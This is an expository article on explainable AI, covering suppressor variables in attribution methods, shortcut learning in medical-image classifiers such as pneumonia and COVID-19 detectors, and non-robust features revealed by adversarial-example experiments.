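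Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a general formula for problems like this one in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. For every unit of weight on the informative feature, the best weight on the suppressor is −*c* × *s₁*/*s₂*, where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor, respectively, and *c* is the correlation between the two noise terms. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, *c* is 0 and the suppressor gets no weight.

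By the same formula, a suppressor can get *more* weight than the informative feature. In another example from the 2013 paper, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The noise in the uninformative channel is on a smaller scale, so the classifier has to magnify it to cancel the noise in the other. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the uninformative one only 0.04, but the combination reaches 0.92. These examples are designed to make the effect easy to see, and uninformative channels in real brain recordings probably get such large weights only occasionally.

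A more everyday suppressor is breakfast, which Martin and Haufe (2026) use as an example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has already eaten. In their simplified model, the reading is

85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate eaten) + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, so knowing only what a patient ate leaves the probability at 15%. Suppose the reading is 135. If the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 0.3%. If the patient ate 20 grams, the expected readings are 93 and 133, and the probability is over 99%. A model that ignored breakfast would have to give both patients the same prediction.

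Martin and Haufe show that Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method, give a large breakfast a negative score for diabetes. The score is negative because a large breakfast can also explain high glucose, but a reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Suppressors can also fail under distribution shift. Suppose the second electrode slips and begins to record interference of the same size but unrelated to the interference at the first. A classifier that still computes *x₁* − *x₂* now adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls to 64%, below the 69% it would achieve without the second electrode. So whether a good model should use a suppressor also depends on the range of conditions the model will encounter.

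### Should an explanation highlight a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most attribution methods fail to do what people want from them, because the methods highlight suppressors. They propose a requirement called the statistical association property, under which any feature that a method scores as important must be statistically associated with the label. Under this requirement, the first electrode in the electrode example could count as important but the second could not.

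Many common methods fail this requirement, including gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For the rule *x₁* − *x₂*, a gradient method gives the two electrodes scores of equal size, 1 and −1. Erasure tests do not expose the problem, because removing the second electrode makes the classifier less accurate. An explanation that highlights that electrode would therefore pass as faithful.

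Haufe and colleagues' argument depends on how people use explanations. Doctors may use them to check whether a model agrees with medical knowledge, and scientists may use them to look for unknown causes of a disease. Both would normally take a high score to mean that the feature has something to do with the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood or other physiological marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease that is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease better by adjusting for sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

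One method that meets the requirement is Pattern, from the 2013 paper. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the example with two perfect electrodes, the output equals *y*. The first electrode scores 1, and the second scores 0 because the heartbeat does not vary with *y*.

The obvious reply is that an explanation of a model has to report what the model uses. An engineer who took the score of 0 to mean that the second electrode was unnecessary might unplug it, and the accuracy would fall to 69%. An older definition of relevance supports this reply. *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method* (Kohavi and Sommerfield, 1995) defines a feature as strongly relevant if removing it makes the best possible classifier worse. The second electrode is strongly relevant by that definition.

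The requirement also causes problems when features are informative only in combination. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. Two features are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Either feature alone leaves the label at 50–50, but together they determine it. Under the requirement, neither feature could count as important, so there would be nothing to highlight. "No association with the label" is therefore ambiguous, because a feature may have no association on its own but a strong one when the other features are known.

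Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. They propose a version of Shapley values that uses knowledge of cause and effect. In the diabetes test, breakfast gets a score of zero because it would provide no information about diabetes if someone had set the patient's glucose directly to a given level. The two features in Ewald and colleagues' example would keep their scores, because each still helps to determine the label when someone sets the other. The drawback is that users need to know the causal structure of the data.

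Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the question. They compared two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the features treated as unknown. The "interventional" version fills them in without regard to the known features, while the "observational" version uses values that would normally accompany the known ones.

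Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked the features for every applicant with both the interventional and the observational version, then set the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking, so it was a better guide to what the model was using. In another experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug, making the response depend on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. It assigned importance to genes that were correlated with the ones in the model, even if the model did not use them.

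This spreading of credit helps a biologist but could mislead someone auditing a model. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths from four features that did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, the observational version gave it some importance. They conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Neither version reliably meets Haufe and colleagues' requirement, since both can highlight suppressors.

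The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend Pattern to more complex models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They compare the features with an approximation of the model's output rather than with the true labels, because using the labels would explain the task instead of the model.

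Part of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to "use" a feature. If an engineer alters only the recording from the second electrode, the output of *x₁* − *x₂* changes. If the heartbeat interference itself becomes stronger, both recordings change by the same amount and the output stays the same. The classifier uses the *recording* of the heartbeat so that its answer does not depend on the heartbeat. Editing one input, as with the horse pictures, can show whether the output depends on that input, but not whether it depends on what the input records.

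The reply to Haufe and colleagues seems right that an attribution highlighting a suppressor can be faithful to what the model relies on. Haufe and colleagues' requirement is better understood as a warning about what readers may infer from such an attribution. A high score for sex in the disease model does not show that sex is associated with the disief, but the clinician can check for an association by comparing how common the disease is in men and women. The same check matters in hiring, where Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to sex either because it favours one sex or because it is removing a difference between the sexes from another measurement.

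## Shortcuts created by the way data were collected

The caption on the horse pictures predicted the label only because of how people had assembled the collection, which made it a shortcut. Most of the closely studied shortcuts come from medicine, where researchers often train models on images from only a few hospitals and a model that fails at other hospitals could harm patients.

### How a hospital becomes a clue

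A shortcut typically arises because a third factor, which statisticians call a confounder, affects both the image and how common the disease is in the data. Suppose hospital A marks its X-rays with a round token and treats many patients with pneumonia, while hospital B uses a square token and treats few. The hospital is the confounder. The token and pneumonia do not affect each other, but a round token shows that the X-ray came from hospital A, where pneumonia is more common.

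If the token carries no further information within a hospital, the probability of pneumonia *y* given the token *t* is

P(*y* | *t*) = Σ P(*y* | *h*) × P(*h* | *t*),

where the sum runs over the hospitals *h*. If 30% of the X-rays at A and 1% of those at B show pneumonia, a round token means a 30% chance of pneumonia and a square one means 1%. Both figures are correct for these two hospitals. But every X-ray at hospital A has a round token, so the token cannot help a doctor there to decide which patients are ill. At a third hospital that also uses round tokens, but where only 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, a model that relied on the token would overestimate the risk thirtyfold.

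### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied real hospitals that differed in this way. They used 42,396 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Some of that gap was probably a real difference in how common pneumonia was, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

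These figures let us estimate how well a model could do using only the hospital. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score, and we randomly pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without.

- In 73% of such pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the model ranks them correctly.
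- In 25%, both are from the same hospital. The scores are tied, which counts as half a success.
- In the remaining 2%, the model ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test images. This method doesn't examine the lungs, yet it gets a score that many readers would take as a sign of a good pneumonia detector.

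They also trained neural networks on the X-rays themselves and tested them on new patients from the same hospitals. For external validation, which means testing a model on data from a source that played no part in its training, they used X-rays from Indiana. The AUROC scores were:

| Training X-rays | Both hospitals mixed | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
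| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixture, but within each hospital it was no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other.

Its score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, a drop that people often cite as the main result, although both of the other networks scored lower there. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margin of error is wide (0.745 to 0.885). The network may have been no worse at reading lungs in Indiana than in New York, because the score of 0.931 never measured that ability.

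The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on the mixture of patients from both hospitals and lower on patients in Indiana. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, it scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixture and 0.641 in Indiana.

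The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to show left and right. Short accounts often mistakenly attribute these heatmaps to a pneumonia model. The pneumonia networks may have used the token too, but other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut.

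The problem would have remained with data from a single hospital. A network could tell whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

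### COVID-19 from two collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this nearly the worst possible case of confounding. Any consistent difference between the sources, however trivial, matches the label perfectly.

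DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the published models. The positive images were 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images were the 112,120 NIH X-rays. They also built a second dataset that seemed safer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. The networks trained on the two datasets had AUROC scores of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing scores 0.5, they lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more.

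The Spanish images did not prevent the problem, apparently because they still came from two collections. One hospital had supplied the negatives and several had supplied the positives, at different times. The researchers also checked whether the complexity of the models was to blame, but simpler models had the same problem. Another possible explanation was that the two datasets defined the disease differently, because some patients with a positive swab have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

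Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Conspicuous marks can get high scores in a heatmap even when a model does not use them, so DeGrave and colleagues looked for other evidence. They trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and the other to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is medically sensible, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually changed their predictions when given the altered images. This shows that the generators had changed features that affected the predictions, but not which of the changes was responsible.

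Editing one feature at a time gave a clearer answer. In one example, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only from over 99.99% to about 99%, so that image still had many other features that favoured the diagnosis. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely or never had such a large effect.

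*Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (Gichoya, 2020) describes an even simpler test of COVID-Net, one of the best-known models. The test used X-rays from two American collections that predate the pandemic, so every positive result had to be wrong. COVID-Net classified 55.3% of the images in one collection and 23.4% in the other as positive for COVID-19.

Better data collection greatly reduced the drop in performance on outside images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared a model trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals in the same months with one trained on COVIDx, a public collection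 from the COVID-Net project. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The other model scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere, so comparing only the internal scores would have favored the model that performed worse on outside images.

Zhang and colleagues also identified two of the shortcuts in COVIDx. They took X-rays with no signs of disease, divided them into two groups at random and changed the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only about sharpness. On COVIDx, this network separated the COVID-19 images from the others with an AUROC of 0.84. A similar network for contrast scored 0.81. Cropping cannot remove sharpness or contrast, because signs of disease are also differences in brightness.

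Gathering data from many hospitals helps less than people might expect. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published model designs on images from 25 British hospitals. The models did adequately on British patients but poorly on patients from Granada in Spain. Shortcuts may not fully explain the difference, since the Granada images were already cropped and came from a deliberately balanced selection of patients.

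These failures probably did little direct harm. In a statement from his computer science school, the Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". COVID-Net had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Answers from the wrong part of the image

If a model can diagnose a disease from an image with the diseased organ removed, it must be using other information. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mask of truth* with about 93,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

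A network trained on whole images detected effusion with an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers blacked out the lungs, but 0.47 when they blacked out everything else. When they kept a rectangle around the lungs instead of only the lungs themselves, the AUROC rose to 0.91. The network was evidently using something near the lungs, although the strange appearance of a cut-out lung may also have contributed to the 0.47. Other networks trained only on images with the whole rectangle removed still scored at least 0.74 on every condition.

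A radiology resident with five years' experience also looked at X-rays with the lungs removed. He found only two of the 35 cases of these conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. He had not trained on thousands of lungless X-rays as some of the networks had, so his result does not prove that the images contained no real signs of disease. The test on outside data is stronger evidence, because the networks trained on lungless X-rays scored only between 0.51 and 0.63 on NIH X-rays. Most of what they had learned was therefore specific to PadChest.

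The same researchers found a less obvious problem in photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and networks did no better than chance, or only slightly better, when the disc was missing. But the scores changed sharply when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one group of patients. This suggests that the networks were using the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap that highlighted the disc would have looked right because it would not have shown which property of the disc the network was using.

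Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, a task for which no part of the image was relevant. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research* attributes the predictions to race, gender, the city and the model of scanner. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that a network could identify with over 95% accuracy the clinic where a knee X-ray was taken, and that the clinics differed in their patients and outcomes.

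Removing one clue did not help much. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill said that a network prevented from using one feature would learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers caution that showing a network can learn such a feature does not prove that it used the feature for another task, and the same applies to Zech and colleagues' hospital detector.

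The knee study combines two kinds of association. The link between scanner and beer exists only because of which clinics took part. The link between gender and beer may hold well outside the study, and a model can infer something about a person's gender from their knee. So the predictions were not necessarily flukes, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that drinking beer changes the knee.

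### Brain scans in black and white

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, report an effect that is harder to classify. They used 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. Researchers had thought that networks might recognise the disease partly from differences in brightness between the brain's grey and white matter. To test this, Tinauer and colleagues turned every point in the scans either black or white, at three different brightness thresholds. This removed the shades of grey but kept some of the shapes. They also compared scans with and without "skull-stripping", a common step in which software removes everything except the brain. The average accuracy was:

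| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

After the skull was removed from the images, the networks did about as well with black-and-white versions as with grey ones, so the differences in brightness were evidently unnecessary. The networks' heatmaps mostly highlighted the edges of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect and suspect that the skull-stripping software adds an unintended clue.

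The experiment supports the claim about brightness better than the claim about the software. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a network that uses the brain's shape may be using a real sign of the disease. Skull-stripping raised the accuracy on grey scans by about ten points, but it could have done so by removing distractions, adding a clue, or both. The high-threshold scans reached 78% without any skull-stripping, so most of the accuracy does not depend on an outline drawn by software.

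### Shortcuts learned without labels

Shortcuts can also enter a model before it is trained to predict a diagnosis. Many medical models now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on general data that developers adapt to particular tasks. Some foundation models learn by comparing images with one another or matching them to captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used explanations to show that PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions, could treat two chest X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. They attribute such effects mainly to the way these models learn, which can favour some features over others even before developers select data for a particular disease.

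The label enters later, when developers train a classifier on top of the model. If writing is more common on the X-rays of sick patients, the classifier can use it as a ready-made shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents tools for finding shortcuts in medical foundation models, warns that a single such flaw can spread to every task developers use the model for. By contrast, a flaw in one of the early COVID-19 classifiers affected only that classifier.

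### Ink on the skin and tubes in the chest

Some shortcuts are traces of a doctor's own judgement. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier that was already on the market, using images of 107 harmless moles. The classifier wrongly identified 17 as melanomas when there was no ink, and 58 when there was ink beside the same moles. When the researchers cropped the images to leave only the mole, the number fell to 3. This probably happened because ink had appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images, since doctors had marked the moles that worried them.

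Chest drains are the hardest case of this kind. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often let the air out through a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the drain instead of the much subtler signs of the pneumothorax.

By most of the usual standards, the drain is a relevant feature. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, and the drains then appear in the images, so no third factor, such as one hospital's equipment, is needed to explain the association. Because doctors everywhere use drains, the association would hold in a test at another hospital. A radiologist who saw a drain would also infer that the patient probably had a pneumothorax.

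It is nevertheless useless for finding patients who need treatment, because they do not have a drain yet. Suppose that 80% of the pneumothorax patients in a test set have a drain, along with 2% of the other patients, and that a model detects drains perfectly but nothing else. Its AUROC would be

0.8 × 0.98 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.89.

Among patients without drains, it would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The model could even be dangerous in an emergency department, because it would treat the absence of a tube as evidence that the patient was well.

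Whether the drain counts as a shortcut depends on how the model will be used. The drain is a good feature for sorting old X-rays by diagnosis, but it is a shortcut for screening new patients because it predicts the label only in data collected after treatment. Testing the model at another hospital will not reveal this shortcut if the X-rays there also include treated patients. Similarly, a model that associates portable scanners with pneumonia may only be reflecting a nurse's or doctor's judgement that the patient was too ill to move. Such a model could be accurate at every hospital without giving staff any new information.

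### What a held-out test set cannot reveal

In all these cases, the people who took or assembled the images left traces in them, and those traces were as informative in the held-out images as in the training images. Testing on more images from the same sources would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

Scoring a model separately on each group of patients can help reveal these shortcuts. The pneumonia network's score fell from 0.931 overall to 0.805 and 0.733 when Zech and colleagues scored each hospital separately, because the network could no longer use the hospital to rank patients. The same calculation was impossible for many COVID-19 datasets, where one source contained no positive images and the other had few or no negative ones. It also requires knowing which groups to separate, and at Mount Sinai nobody had thought beforehand to separate the two departments'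 scanners.

Testing on outside data does not require such a guess, and it still exposes large problems. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the best models on four widely used collections had internal AUROC scores between 0.85 and 0.94, and that scores fell by 0.2 to 0.3 in some tests on other collections. But scores can also fall because another hospital labels diseases differently or sees harder cases. Zech and colleagues note that an outside score can even be higher, for example if the outside test set contains only clear-cut cases with carefully checked labels.

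A model can also keep its score at a new hospital while relying on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether an X-ray had been taken from the front or the back, at both familiar and new hospitals. The position of the patient's shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. So even the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate how much the networks had learned about the disease.

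## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can usually see a shortcut such as a metal token or a chest drain once they know where to look. Image classifiers also use patterns that people cannot see even when they know exactly where to look, and some of these patterns still predict the label in new images.

The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In a famous case, a network classified a photograph of a panda correctly, then classified it as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that was too small for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many such mistakes occur because networks learn features that really do predict the label, and the alterations reverse those features. Researchers had tended to regard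 the mistakes as flaws in the networks.

### Features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They start with two classes, so the label *y* is either 1 or −1, and they scale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1. In the definitions, E stands for the average over the data.

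- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label: E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0.
- A useful feature is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging change an attacker may make: E[inf *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0. Here δ is a change to the input, and "inf" means the lowest value that any permitted δ can produce.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it is useful but fails the condition for robustness for every γ ≥ 0.

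Researchers choose which changes to permit, and normally pick ones that people would hardly notice.

A feature can be useful for prediction even if people cannot see it. Suppose a model classifies greyscale photographs of cats and dogs, each with 10,000 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 255. On average, a pixel is half a level brighter than usual in the cat photographs and half a level darker in the dog photographs. Nobody could see this, because each pixel also varies from one photograph to the next with a standard deviation of 25 levels. But if the pixels vary independently, the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 25/√10,000 = 0.25 levels. Half a level is two of these standard deviations, so the average brightness identifies the animal correctly about 98% of the time.

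An attacker who may change each pixel by one level can darken a cat photograph enough to lower its average from about +0.5 to about −0.5. The same rule then gives the answer "dog" 98% of the time. For comparison, the table includes a score for pointed ears, which averages 20 for cats and −20 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 20. The same attack changes this score by at most 1 point.

| Feature | Correct answers | E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] | Correct answers under attack | E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] under attack |
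|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 84% | 0.71 | 83% | 0.67 |
| Average brightness | 98% | 0.89 | 2% | −0.89 |

Both features are useful, but only the ears are robustly useful. Average brightness would not work this well in real photographs, because their pixels do not vary independently. But a neural network can combine pixels in far more complicated ways.

Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct answers on unaltered images, so the network learns to rely more on brightness than on ears. In adversarial training, the computer finds the most damaging permitted change to each training image at each step and trains the network on the altered version. Relying on brightness then leads to errors, while relying on the ears still works.

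### A training set that looks mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features could help. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet. The steps were:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, for example "deer" for a photograph of a cat.
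3. Alter the pixels very slightly, so that the network classifies the photograph as the target class.
4. Label the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, it is still obviously a cat and the label "deer" is wrong.
5. Train a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule: every cat became "deer", every deer became "dog", and so on through the classes. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs was:

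| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is the lowest but the most surprising. In that training set, visible features predict the labels perfectly, because everything that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned this rule would get every ordinary photograph wrong. But the photographs labelled "cat", which show birds, also contain a faint pattern that the original network associated with cats. Ordinary photographs of cats contain this pattern too, so the new network could recognise many of them without having trained on a correctly labelled cat.

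The experiment implies that an attacker could corrupt training data in a way that a person inspecting it would not notice. Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the attacker could keep all the correct labels and alter only the pixels. By the same logic, a network trained on that data would misclassify ordinary photographs according to the attacker's rule 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

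Non-robust features can also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If the features are in the data, networks trained separately will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the photographs with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

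### Training on visible features only

The other construction is meant to keep the robust features and remove the rest. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded its features for each photograph, meaning the numbers in the last layer before the output. They then started from a different photograph, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until the network's features matched the recorded ones. They gave the result the original photograph's label. What remained of the starting photograph carried no information about that label, so in principle only the robust network's features could help predict it.

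An ordinary network trained on these images did well on normal photographs and also resisted some attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network classified 84.5% of normal photographs correctly, and 42.2% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 levels out of 255. A network trained on the original photographs classified only 3.7% correctly under the same attack.

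The protection was far from complete. When changes of 8 levels were possible, the network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network that was itself adversarially trained. Crawford and colleagues used the first network to build another set of images, which looked much like those made with an ordinary, non-robust network. The first network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features, although its training images came from a robust network. So changing the data alone may not control which features a network learns.

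### Why a faithful explanation may look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations of those models cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. On this view, attribution methods that smooth their heatmaps, or otherwise make them look more natural, hide features that the model uses. To get explanations that are both, developers would have to change how they train the model.

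A simplified case that Ilyas and colleagues analyse helps to show why. Each measurement follows a normal distribution, with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. If the measurements vary independently within each class, the best classifier weights each by μ/σ², where σ² is its variance. In the cat and dog example, the ear score gets a weight of 20/400 = 0.05, and average brightness gets 0.5/0.0625 = 8. A gradient explanation of this classifier would correctly score brightness 160 times as high as the ears.

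Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if each measurement were noisier than it is. In their formula, it replaces σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ is smaller for a stronger attacker. With λ = 1, the variance of the ear score barely changes, from 400 to 402, but that of brightness rises from 0.0625 to about 1.28. The weight on brightness falls to 0.39, which is about 8 times the weight on the ears instead of 160. The explanation now gives more prominence to something people can see because the classifier itself has changed.

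Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, show a similar contrast in gradient heatmaps for a kidney scan. The heatmap for an adversarially trained network concentrated on relevant anatomy and stayed stable when they altered the scan slightly. The heatmap for an ordinary network looked almost like noise and changed a great deal under the same alterations. The noisy heatmap could accurately reflect what the ordinary network responds to, though a developer might blame the attribution method for the noise.

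Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether people understood any explanations, so the conclusion is an inference from their classification experiments. It also does not rule out more general explanations, such as truthfully saying that a classifier relies on a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. People would understand this explanation, but it would not help them judge whether the pattern has anything to do with cats.

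### How much of the effect is real

The 63.3% accuracy with random targets overstates what non-robust features can do. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the same altered photographs using only provably robust features, and it still classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Altering a photograph towards "cat" makes its visible features very slightly more cat-like, and when the targets are random, a model can learn from even this small correlation. With fixed targets, the visible features are consistently paired with the wrong label, and Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

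Eric Wallace raised another objection, that the new network may simply have been copying the old one. The philosopher Buckner describes this argument in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). The altered photographs came from a network trained on correct labels, so its knowledge could have leaked into them, much as language models can pass on hidden traits through training data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that the leaked knowledge could only have consisted of non-robust features.

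Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. He altered photographs so that one network gave the wrong answer while ten others, trained in the same way, still gave the right one. The alterations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets:

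| How the training photographs were altered | Correct on ordinary photographs | Answers that followed the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| To fool one network only | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When the alterations were specific to one network, the new network learned only the visible rule, under which cats are "deer". Even with the standard method, it followed that rule more often than it gave correct answers. When Nakkiran limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, it gave correct answers more often than it followed the rule (33.2% against 27.3%). How strongly a network favours invisible features over visible ones therefore depends on how the researchers altered the photographs.

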